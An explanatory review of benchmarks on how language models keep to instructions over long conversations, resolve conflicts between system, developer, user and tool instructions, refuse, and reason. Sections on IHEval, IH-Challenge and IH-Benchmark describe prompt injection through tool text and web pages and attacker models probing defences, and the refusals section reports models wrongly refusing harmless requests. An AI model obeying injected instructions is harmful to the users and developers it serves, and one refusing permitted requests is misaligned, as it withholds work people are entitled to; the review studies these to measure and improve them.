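A chat application normally sends the model the whole conversation each time it needs a reply. If the conversation outgrows the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the application may drop the oldest turns, along with any instructions in them. More often, the instruction is still in the text, but the model doesn't find it or doesn't connect it to the new request. A model can also go wrong before the user has finished explaining, by guessing at missing details and keeping to its guess when the details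 arrive. These failures need different remedies, and a falling test score alone doesn't show which of them occurred.

### Tests from 2024

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages. The second and third turns each added a constraint, and the earlier ones stayed in force. According to Kutomanov's review, all 14 models became less compliant with each successive turn, and OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over the three turns. As conversations went on, models more often broke constraints they had met earlier. They also made more errors in Hindi, Russian and Chinese.

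Later turns had more constraints, so these results can't show whether the conversation itself reduced compliance. Harada and colleagues also found that compliance fell as they added instructions turn by turn, much as it does when a single prompt contains them all.

*MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem but includes an experiment that helps with it. Models answered questions about images over up to 20 turns. Between questions, the user gave up to six lasting instructions, such as to start every sentence with a certain letter, and a program checked each reply. The share of instructions followed, averaged over three models, fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. The researchers then repeated all the instructions at the end of the model's input.

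| Model | Instructions only where the user gave them | All repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 97.4% |

The paper reports an average gain of 22.3 points and concludes that the main difficulty was retrieving the instructions. Claude's results fit this well, since the reminder removed almost 90% of its failures. The reminder removed only about half of Gemini's failures, and Gemini still broke a quarter of the instructions with it. The people who wrote reference answers followed 94% of the instructions, though rewriting an answer to fit them took about ten minutes.

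Repeating the instructions also made the models more consistent, but still not reliable. When each model wrote four replies to the same turn, all four replies followed every instruction 16% of the time without the reminder and 43% of the time with it.

### Fifty turns in SEQUOR

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested much longer conversations and varied when the constraints were introduced. They extracted 1,446 constraints from real chats, including "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use the word 'and'". They dropped constraints that models usually satisfied without being told to, and those on which judge models often disagreed.

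Each conversation has 50 questions that a made-up person might ask during the day, and none depends on an earlier answer. The model's own replies form the rest of the conversation. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades every reply, and a reply passes only if it meets every constraint in effect at that point.

| When constraints arrive | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Average fall, 11 models |
|---|---|---|
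| One at the start | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| Three at the start | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| One at the start, replaced every ten turns | 11.5 | 22.7 |
| One at the start, two more at turns 11 and 21 | 40.0 | 65.4 |

The falls are measured in percentage points from the first turn to the fiftieth. The paper's headline figures are drops of more than 11% with one constraint and more than 40% when constraints accumulate. These are close to the results for Gemini, the best model tested, and a typical model did much worse.

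The last row mixes two effects, because those conversations begin with one constraint and end with three. Conversations that had three constraints from the start are a fairer comparison. Average accuracy with accumulating constraints fell below theirs once the third constraint was added, so spreading constraints over a conversation seems to do some harm beyond the effect of their number.

The judge probably didn't cause the decline. It graded each reply without seeing the rest of the conversation, so it should not have graded later replies more strictly. When tested on answers that other models had written to satisfy or break a constraint, it recognized 98.8% of the violations and 88.3% of the compliant answers. Errors at those rates would lower every score and slightly understate the decline. Deliberate violations are probably easier to spot than accidental ones, though, so the judge may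 have missed more in the real conversations.

Constraints being cut from the context window explain at most some of the decline. Canaverde and colleagues removed old text when a conversation exceeded a model's context window, which could have deleted a constraint from the first turn. GPT-OSS-120B was the most likely to lose a constraint this way, because its conversations with a single lasting constraint averaged 95,000 tokens. But its score fell by 35.5 points in those conversations and by 45.5 points when a new constraint arrived every ten turns, so that the current one was always recent. Gemini's window holds more than a million tokens and its conversations averaged about 34,000, so it presumably had every constraint available throughout.

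Whenever a new constraint replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't prevent a model from following a new instruction. After each replacement, though, accuracy often fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation.

### Four to ten turns in ComplexIF

Xu and colleagues found no such decline in ComplexIF. The half of the benchmark that programs check has 1,245 conversations of four to ten user turns, each with one to three constraints from IFBench. The first constraint comes in the opening message and any others come later. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies in advance. The model under test writes only the last reply, which must meet every constraint.

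The 14 models passed 25.1% of these tasks on average, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4%. Conversation length made no detectable difference. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply.

On the half with rubrics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 76.5%. Models met 90.6% of individual criteria on average, but they passed 75.7% of tasks with one to three criteria and only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20.

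A model that misses a constraint from an early turn has not always forgotten it. In one of the failures, a user asked for a poem in which the last word of each sentence became the first word of the next, then asked for a revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 was evidently still applying the rule, because it got two of the three links right and came close on the third, following "sea" with "Sea-light".

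In another conversation, the system prompt limited the assistant's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and told it to acknowledge this limit. Four turns later, the user asked what was popular in June 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro offered the "absolute latest playbook" without acknowledging the limit. Its reply still had the playful tone and emoji that the system prompt required, so it had not ignored the whole prompt.

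### Why only SEQUOR found a decline

Conversation length could account for much of the difference. With one constraint, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's score in SEQUOR fell by an average of about 0.2 points per turn, which would be just over one point between turns four and ten if the decline was steady. ComplexIF estimates a gain of 0.53 points per turn with a standard error of 0.46, so its data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of about 1.4. A decline as slow as Gemini's could easily have gone unnoticed. Models in SEQUOR lost about 0.5 points per turn on average, just outside that range.

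The two tests also differ in the earlier replies a model sees. In SEQUOR, a reply that breaks a constraint stays in the conversation, and the simulated user never objects. The model may treat that reply as a precedent. This would explain why accuracy recovered when a new constraint arrived, since no earlier reply had broken it yet. In ComplexIF, the earlier replies come from strong models, so they probably follow instructions better than the replies many of the tested models would have written. Neither study tested this explanation, but one could give SEQUOR's models a history of compliant replies and see whether the decline disappears.

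The type of constraint probably matters too. Many of SEQUOR's constraints concern a style or persona that a model can adopt easily and then gradually drop. IFBench's constraints often require exact control over words and sentences, which is difficult for models even immediately after the instruction. Of the ComplexIF tasks analyzed, 36% were not solved by any model, so those tasks can't show a decline.

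ComplexIF's selection of tasks may also have hidden an effect of conversation length. The strong model that had written a conversation produced up to eight final replies, and the researchers kept the task only if at least one reply met every constraint. This ensured that each task was solvable, but it would also have removed any task in which a long conversation caused the strong model to lose track of a constraint in all eight attempts.

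The results are compatible. Any loss in instruction following over four to ten turns is small compared with the effect of adding constraints, but over 50 turns it can be large, at least for the mostly small and open models in SEQUOR.

### More constraints, and easier ones

In ComplexIF, scores fell less as constraints were added than they would have if failures were independent. The third column below gives the average scores expected under independence, calculated by squaring or cubing each model's pass rate with one constraint and averaging the results.

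| Constraints | Tasks passed | Expected if failures were independent | Individual constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 12.3% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 37.6% |

Part of the gap arises because models met individual constraints more often when a task had two or three of them. The filter is a more likely cause of this than extra constraints making the others easier. A task with three constraints was kept only if a strong model met all three in one reply, which would tend to remove the hardest constraints from longer lists.

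The remaining gap is about 3 points with two constraints and 6 with three. Xu and colleagues attribute it to some tasks making every constraint in them hard to follow, which causes failures to cluster. Failures also clustered in Vasileva's test.

The filter also weakens ComplexIF's conclusion that adding constraints doesn't make each one harder to meet. Vasileva, who discarded only impossible combinations, found that compliance with individual constraints fell steadily as more were added. ComplexIF's compliance rates could have stayed flat because easier constraints offset a similar fall.

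*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) filtered in the opposite direction, keeping only conversations that at least three of six leading models failed. The best of the six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4%. In 69 of the 273 conversations, the model has to keep following an instruction from the first message, such as never to suggest films rated 15 or 18 in Britain. The others test related abilities, such as remembering a nut allergy when asked for dessert recipes. Because one filter removed tasks that were too hard and the other removed tasks that were too easy, neither score shows how often models fail in ordinary conversations.

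### When a request arrives in pieces

In the tests above, the user states each instruction completely, but people often start with a vague request and supply the details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn.

One request was a math problem about a boy preparing for a snowball fight. He makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready, then mentions the fight, the rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give three hours, and it then has to replace that answer with the correct one, five hours.

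The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries, and ran every conversation ten times. GPT-4o-mini played the user. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models often had several chances. Even so, when the request came in pieces, they scored on average 39% lower than when they received it complete. When the same pieces came together in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

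Laban and colleagues also separated a model's best performance from its consistency. For each request, they calculated two numbers from the scores of the ten runs:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Splitting the requests across several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Good and bad runs of the same request typically differed by about 50 points out of 100.

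This suggests that models could often still complete the task but did so much less consistently. However, aptitude is a generous measure, because on a task with only right and wrong answers, a model that succeeds in two of ten runs has the same aptitude as one that succeeds in all ten. A small fall in aptitude can therefore hide a large fall in a user's chance of success.

Setting the temperature to zero, which nearly eliminates random variation, lowered GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete requests. With split requests, unreliability stayed around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

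Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models answering too early. The models filled gaps with assumptions, relied on their earlier wrong answers and gave too little weight to what the user said in the middle of the conversation. The number of turns alone wasn't enough to cause the loss. When the researchers had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, neither did worse than with the whole document at once. A new sentence hardly changes the translation of the previous ones, unlike a new condition in a programming task, which can change the entire program.

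### Where repeating the instructions falls short

If the only problem were finding the pieces, repeating them all at the end should restore the original score. The researchers tried this on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in its original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
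| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered only about half of the loss. In both the second and fourth rows, the last message the model receives contains every piece, but in the fourth it follows a conversation that includes the model's own wrong answers. The model scored 14 to 18 points lower in the fourth row, even though it had extra chances to answer correctly along the way. This is good evidence that early guesses do harm that a reminder can't undo.

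A reminder at the end is therefore a sensible remedy for standing rules, such as those in MMMT-IF, and an application can add one automatically. But it works less well once the model has committed to a wrong answer. Laban and colleagues advise users to then ask the model to list everything they have told it, and to paste that list into a new conversation, which won't contain the failed attempts.

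Training may also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to answer a request given in pieces the way they answer the same request given all at once, and reports that this can largely close the performance gap between the two. The five models it trained had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help larger models.

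## IHEval and instructions that conflict

InstructGPT received instructions only from the person writing the prompt. An assistant inside an application now receives them from the laboratory that trained it, the developer who wrote the system prompt, the user, and sometimes a web page or email that a tool has fetched. When these instructions conflict, the assistant can't follow all of them, so a grader can't score compliance until someone has decided which source should take priority.

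### Ranking the sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the ranking that most later work uses, in which the system message comes first, then the user, then text from tools. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher ones. If a developer sets up a car sales assistant, for example, it should answer in Spanish when the user asks. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

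OpenAI has since split the top level in two. The system message now holds OpenAI's own instructions, and a separate developer message holds what other companies' models call the system prompt. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the new order (system, developer, user, tool) as a rule for narrowing down the acceptable responses:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response belongs to both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

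B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy source *i*. The model starts with the highest source and works down, skipping whatever would leave it with no acceptable response. Here is how that works for an invented cooking assistant:

| Source | Instruction | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Never help anyone build a weapon | Follow it |
| Developer | Discuss only cooking | Follow it |
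| Developer | Write only in English | Follow it |
| User | Give me a recipe for onion soup | Follow it |
| User | Write it in French | Ignore it |
| User | Use at most 100 words | Follow it |
| Web page | Tell readers to buy their pans from this shop | Ignore it |

The model has to apply the rule to each instruction separately. If it treated the user's three instructions together, it would discard the one about soup along with the one about French. The last row needs another rule, because recommending the shop doesn't violate any higher-priority instruction. Wallace and colleagues added one by training their model to ignore every instruction it found on a web page.

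The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, also ranks the company's own rules. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a small set of hard rules outranks anyone's instructions, so a model should not help a user make a bomb. A larger set of defaults ranks lowest, and users or developers can override them. A policy against abuse is one of these defaults, so a model should generally roast a user who asks for it.

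Wallace and colleagues taught the ranking to GPT-3.5 Turbo with two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For most conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including kinds not in its training data, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

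### How far accuracy falls in IHEval

Wallace and colleagues tested only OpenAI's models and only instructions related to security. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from five families on nine tasks, with 3,538 examples that programs can mark. Each task has three versions. The reference version puts all the instructions in a single user message. The aligned version spreads compatible instructions over several sources. The conflict version includes an instruction from a lower-ranked source that is incompatible with one from a higher-ranked source. A model that does well on the reference and aligned versions but badly on the conflict version can do the task but doesn't follow the ranking.

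| Type of task | Example of a conflict | GPT-4o, reference | GPT-4o, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (2 tasks) | The user asks for a format that the system message rules out | 87.8 | 50.3 |
| Language tasks (3) | The system message says to extract verbs, and the user asks for a translation | 89.3 | 71.7 |
| Security (2) | The user tries to get past a password check | 99.8 | 94.0 |
| Tool use (2) | Text from a tool contains an instruction of its own | 92.1 | 63.2 |

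GPT-4o was the best of the 13 models at resolving conflicts. It did far better on security than on formatting, as one might expect if OpenAI had trained it mainly on attacks. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that such training explains its lead, since other models matched it when nothing conflicted:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
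| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

In 87% of failures on formatting tasks, the model followed only the lower-ranked instruction. Occasionally a model combined the two instructions, as when Claude 3 Sonnet extracted the verbs and translated them into Spanish.

Models seem to favor the most recent instruction. In two-turn conversations about formatting, the six models in the table averaged 59.5 when only the first user turn conflicted with the system message, and 17.7 when both turns did. This tendency is useful when a user changes their mind, but it works against developers, whose instructions always appear before the user's.

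How strictly the instructions were worded also affected scores, although the ranking should apply regardless of wording. On the text-generation task, the average score was 28.3 when both instructions were mildly worded. It rose to 50.6 when only the system message was strict and fell to 10.4 when only the conflicting instruction was strict. Stating the ranking at the top of the system message barely helped. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 14.0 to 17.1, while GPT-4o got worse on language tasks, security and tool use.

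IHEval allows a brief introductory remark but marks down a model that asks which of the conflicting instructions to follow. This is harsh, since some developers would prefer the model to ask.

### Format conflicts and social cues

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used even simpler conflicts, such as one instruction to write at least ten sentences and another to write fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of opposing constraints. They put the developer's constraint in the system message and the user's beside the task, and tested each pair both ways round. When given one constraint, the six models obeyed it 80% to 91% of the time. When the two conflicted, they obeyed the developer's constraint from 6.8% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B) to 47.0% (GPT-4o).

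Each constraint came from the developer in half the cases, so a model that ignored the labels and always chose, for example, lowercase over capitals would obey the developer half the time. Rates as low as 10% mean that a model usually followed the user's constraint or neither one. When given no ranking, all six models strongly favored lowercase and answers of at least ten sentences.

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible reason for the weak effect of the labels. A model receives all its messages as one sequence of tokens, and only short markers show where each came from. When the researchers relabeled system messages as user messages, three open models gave the text almost the same share of their attention as before. Attention measures how much a model draws on each part of the input. It is only a rough guide to influence, but the result suggests that the markers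 alone do little and that a model has to learn in training which messages take priority.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether models respond better to the kinds of authority that people write about. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing.

| Model | Developer over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* paper over blog | Majority over minority |
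|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

They conclude that social cues control models more reliably than the system and user labels. However, the comparison is not quite fair because the prompt layouts differed. In the first column, the favored constraint always came first and the other stood next to the task. In the other columns, the researchers varied the order, so a model that ignored status could score up to 50%. Only the four rates above 50% show that a model followed the higher-status source more often than the other. Social cues clearly sway GPT-4o mini, and an expert majority sways Claude, but Qwen's rise from 10.1% to 47.0% could come entirely from the change in layout.

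Marking the particular constraint that should take priority improved obedience. General guidance about priority in the system message raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience from 20.3% to 44.3%, and marking the constraint as well raised it to 76.8%. For GPT-4o, the guidance alone lowered obedience from 47.0% to 36.6%, but guidance with marking raised it to 71.4%.

### Keeping to a system prompt

Most users of an application never try to override the developer, so it also matters how well models follow a system prompt in ordinary use. SysBench tests this with 500 system prompts adapted from real ones, each with five user turns. About a fifth of the 2,500 user messages conflict with the system prompt. GPT-4o grades the replies against human-written checklists, and its grades matched people's more than 94% of the time.

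GPT-4o satisfied every relevant constraint in 77.8% of its replies to compatible messages and 71.4% of its replies to conflicting ones. The gap is much smaller than in IHEval, partly because a reply to a conflicting message only has to satisfy the developer, while a reply to a compatible one has to satisfy both the developer and the user. This is probably also why GPT-3.5 did better on conflicting messages (47.7% against 41.9%).

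GPT-4o completed all five turns without a violation in about 32% of conversations, slightly more than the 26% expected if its failures were independent. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of turns, just as it does with the number of constraints, so the falling share of conversations without a violation doesn't necessarily show instability, as Qin and colleagues suggest it does.

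The decline in SEQUOR's long conversations might occur because a model's own violations encourage later ones. When SysBench replaced earlier replies with correct ones, compliance improved if later questions depended on earlier answers. If the questions were independent, as in SEQUOR, the changes were no larger than random variation, but SysBench's five turns may be too few for such an effect to appear.

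### Training and testing in 2026

OpenAI's IH-Challenge uses reinforcement learning to train models on conflicting instructions. Each task pairs a simple high-ranking instruction, such as avoiding a certain word, with a checker. An attacker model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the model in training, and revises the message if the model resists it, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The tasks stay easy so that failures come from mishandling the ranking of instructions rather than from a lack of skill.

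Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's own multi-turn conversations, it improved from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer. Paid testers who could keep revising their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

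Other researchers are changing what the training examples contain. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) turns each pair of conflicting instructions into two examples, swapping which instruction comes from the system and which from the user. Each instruction takes priority in one example, so a model can't succeed through a fixed preference of the kind Geng and colleagues found. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on a ranking with five levels, whereas earlier published methods had at most three or four. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a test with up to 12 levels.

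In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, independently tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. When the system prompt conflicted with the user, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1%, and the open model Qwen3-235B scored 60.4%. Models did worst when the system prompt banned all tool use, a rule they followed only 53.2% of the time.

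These scores can't be compared directly with IHEval's. Many of the new test's rules are prohibitions, which a model can satisfy by refusing, whereas IHEval requires it to carry out the developer's task. Some of the new test's system prompts also warn the model against attempts to override them. But on a set of direct requests where the system prompt had no such warning, GPT-5.4 still followed the system prompt's rule 98.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 91.9%. IHEval's 2025 figures are therefore probably much too low for the best current models. They may still be about right for some others, since Qwen3-235B followed the rule in only 33.1% of the same cases.

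Models are also still sensitive to wording. Average compliance on those requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when added clauses strengthened the rule and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models are unlikely to follow the ranking robustly without additional training. That seems right when a prompt states the ranking only in general terms, but a developer who firmly protects one specific rule can improve compliance a lot without any training.

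McCauley and colleagues also tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text returned by tools. Models should treat such text as information for the task and not follow instructions in it, unless a higher source gives it some authority, as when a developer tells the model to obey a permission checker. Average compliance with this principle was 69.6%, lower than in conflicts between developer and user. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every injected instruction, while Qwen3-235B resisted 5.4%.

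### Refusals

Under the ranking, a model must refuse when a user asks for something that the laboratory's hard rules forbid and no part of the request is acceptable. InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests, and laboratories have since added training examples in which the right response is to decline. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", in which the model gives whatever help it safely can.

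IH-Challenge shows that refusal is closely tied to how a model ranks instructions. The researchers put a written safety policy in the system message and tested GPT-5-Mini on difficult conversations about forbidden subjects. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7% after training, and it remained about as helpful. The training tasks were mostly simple ones about words, formats and passwords, so the model appears to have learned a general tendency to put the higher-ranked instruction first.

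Models trained to refuse can also refuse when they shouldn't, and how often they do depends heavily on the requests. IH-Benchmark tested whether models help with permitted topics when no instructions conflict, and a judge model marked only 0.46% of responses as refusals. Guo and colleagues used harder cases, rewriting harmless requests to look forbidden. One was a request for a password that the system message had said was not confidential. GPT-5-Mini failed 21% of these tasks. After training that included similar tasks, it failed almost none, but its score on another set of harmless password requests hardly changed (91% before and 90% after). Neither test includes harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, so these figures are little guide to how often models wrongly refuse users who ask such questions.

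A single compliance rate can't distinguish a wrongful refusal from a correct one. A grader needs to know first whether a higher rule forbids the request:

| | Model does what the user asked | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Request is allowed | Compliance | Wrongful refusal |
| A higher rule forbids it | Violation | Correct refusal |

An ordinary instruction-following test counts every refusal as a failure, even when the request is to explain how to make a bomb in under 50 words. But a model that refuses everything would score well on a test made up only of forbidden requests. McCauley and colleagues guarded against this by scoring harmless requests separately. They also had a judge examine 10,000 responses that had resisted an injected instruction, and 96% had fully or substantially completed the user's task.

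In the strictest version of IH-Benchmark's system prompts, the model had to follow the rule and also decline in a prescribed way, so a correct refusal could fail because of its wording. DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 88.6% to 41.1% when this requirement was added, but because the score combines both requirements, it doesn't show whether the model broke the original rule more often or just declined in its own words.

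To measure the effect of not training against wrongful refusals, Guo and colleagues trained another version of GPT-5-Mini without the harmless tasks. It scored slightly higher on conflicts than the version trained on all the tasks (95.7% against 94.1%), so a test of conflicts alone would have ranked it first. But it did much worse on harmless requests (83.1% against 95.0%), and its helpfulness score in the safety tests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

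## Whether reasoning helps a model follow instructions

Besides training a model to follow instructions, developers can have it reason through a request before answering, so that it can list the constraints, draft an answer and check it. This often helps with mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it helps models follow instructions.

A model can write a reasoning trace in two ways. In prompted reasoning, the user tells an ordinary model to think step by step. In built-in reasoning, the model has learned in training to write a trace before it answers, and users can often switch this off.

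### Lower scores after step-by-step prompting

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine constraints that depend on one another. They compared direct answers with answers that followed an instruction to reason step by step. The scores are shares of constraints satisfied, and these are seven of the models:

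| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, step by step | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
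| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |

Reasoning lowered IFEval scores by an average of 5.6 points across the 13 models listed in the paper. Only Mixtral improved. On ComplexBench, every model did worse with reasoning.

The researchers then read the answers in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with formats such as valid JSON and with unusual requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when models focused on the content and missed a simple requirement such as a word limit, or when they added seemingly helpful extras, such as English text in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

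It is hard to tell from single examples what the reasoning contributed. One prompt required the model to repeat the request before proposing a name for a fashion company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not repeat the request when answering directly but did when reasoning, which the researchers count as a success for reasoning. But the reasoning trace contains nothing about repeating the request, and the model chooses the name "Cipher" there but proposes "Thread" in its answer.

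### Attention to the constraints

To find out why reasoning hurts, Li and colleagues measured how much attention models paid to the words that state the constraints. They averaged the attention on those words over the whole answer and compared the two runs:

attention drop = average when answering directly − average when answering after reasoning

Attention to the constraints in the prompt fell in most cases. That alone proves little, because a model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the preceding text, so a long reasoning trace leaves less for the prompt. The trace may also restate the constraints, and the measure excludes attention to the restatement.

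Within the reasoning runs of the small Qwen model that the researchers analyze most closely, attention to the constraints dropped further when reasoning made the answer less compliant than when reasoning made it more compliant. This fits their explanation that reasoning distracts models from the constraints, but it doesn't show that the lost attention caused the failures.

### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four remedies and compared each with step-by-step reasoning. The remedies look less effective when their scores are compared with those for direct answers. The table shows how many of the 13 listed models improved on IFEval.

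| Remedy | Better than step-by-step reasoning | Better than answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model corrected examples | 6 | 2 |
| Have the model review its answer and revise it if necessary | 10 | 7 |
| Let the model decide whether to reason | 9 | 1 |
| Let a separate classifier decide | 11 | 3 |

The researchers recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy, but it has to be trained on each model's own results. Ten of the 13 models would have scored higher on IFEval by never reasoning than by using the classifier, though the comparison is rough because the classifier was trained on half of the prompts and scored only on the other half. On ComplexBench, the classifier mostly brought scores back to about the level of answers given without reasoning.

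Having the model review its answer worked best relative to direct answering on IFEval, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score from 63.6 to 74.3. But it requires a second pass, and on ComplexBench most models scored lower with it than with step-by-step reasoning alone. The researchers describe the gains from giving models corrected examples as modest, but the examples cut Llama 3.1 70B's IFEval score from 77.3 to 44.5.

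### Whether mathematical training erodes compliance

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning to reason makes a model worse at following instructions. Their test, MathIF, has 420 math problems, each with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering without commas. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7% of the problems. Models met the constraints more often on grade-school problems than on competition problems.

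The researchers also trained four Qwen2.5 models on math problems, using demonstrations with long traces, reinforcement learning or both. The general 7-billion-parameter model's task-level rate fell from 16.0% to 7.9% after the demonstrations, to 7.6% after both stages and to 10.5% after reinforcement learning alone. The other three models started at 10% or below, which left little room for a decline, and they complied on at most nine fewer problems out of 420.

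These results show that training on mathematics alone can make models worse at following instructions, but they do not show that reasoning itself does. The reward depended on correct answers and, in one variant, on using the markers that set off the reasoning trace, so it did not encourage the models to follow a user's constraints. Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, whose reinforcement learning covered more than mathematics, improved on IFEval during that stage.

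Fu and colleagues also blame long traces, which put more text between the instruction and the answer. Models complied less when traces were longer, but they also complied less on harder problems, which probably produce longer traces. In a better test, the researchers extended the trace and then repeated the constraints at its end. This raised Qwen3-32B's task-level rate from 43.8% to 59.3%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Reminders also helped in long conversations, so the distance between the constraints and the answer probably explains some of the failures. Li and colleagues, however, found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and compliance.

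### Large gains in ComplexIF

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning helped three open models on the half of ComplexIF that is checked by programs. The Qwen models ran with different sampling settings when reasoning was on, as recommended for them, which may explain part of their gains.

| Model | Reasoning | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On | 28.0% |
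| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low effort | 12.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medium effort | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High effort | 23.1% |

With reasoning on, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 27-billion-parameter one without it. But reasoning lengthened the Qwen models' responses from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100, including the reasoning trace, and GPT-OSS's responses grew from 767 tokens at low effort to 4,088 at high effort. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan for the constraints and check them, but they didn't test this.

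### Why the studies disagree

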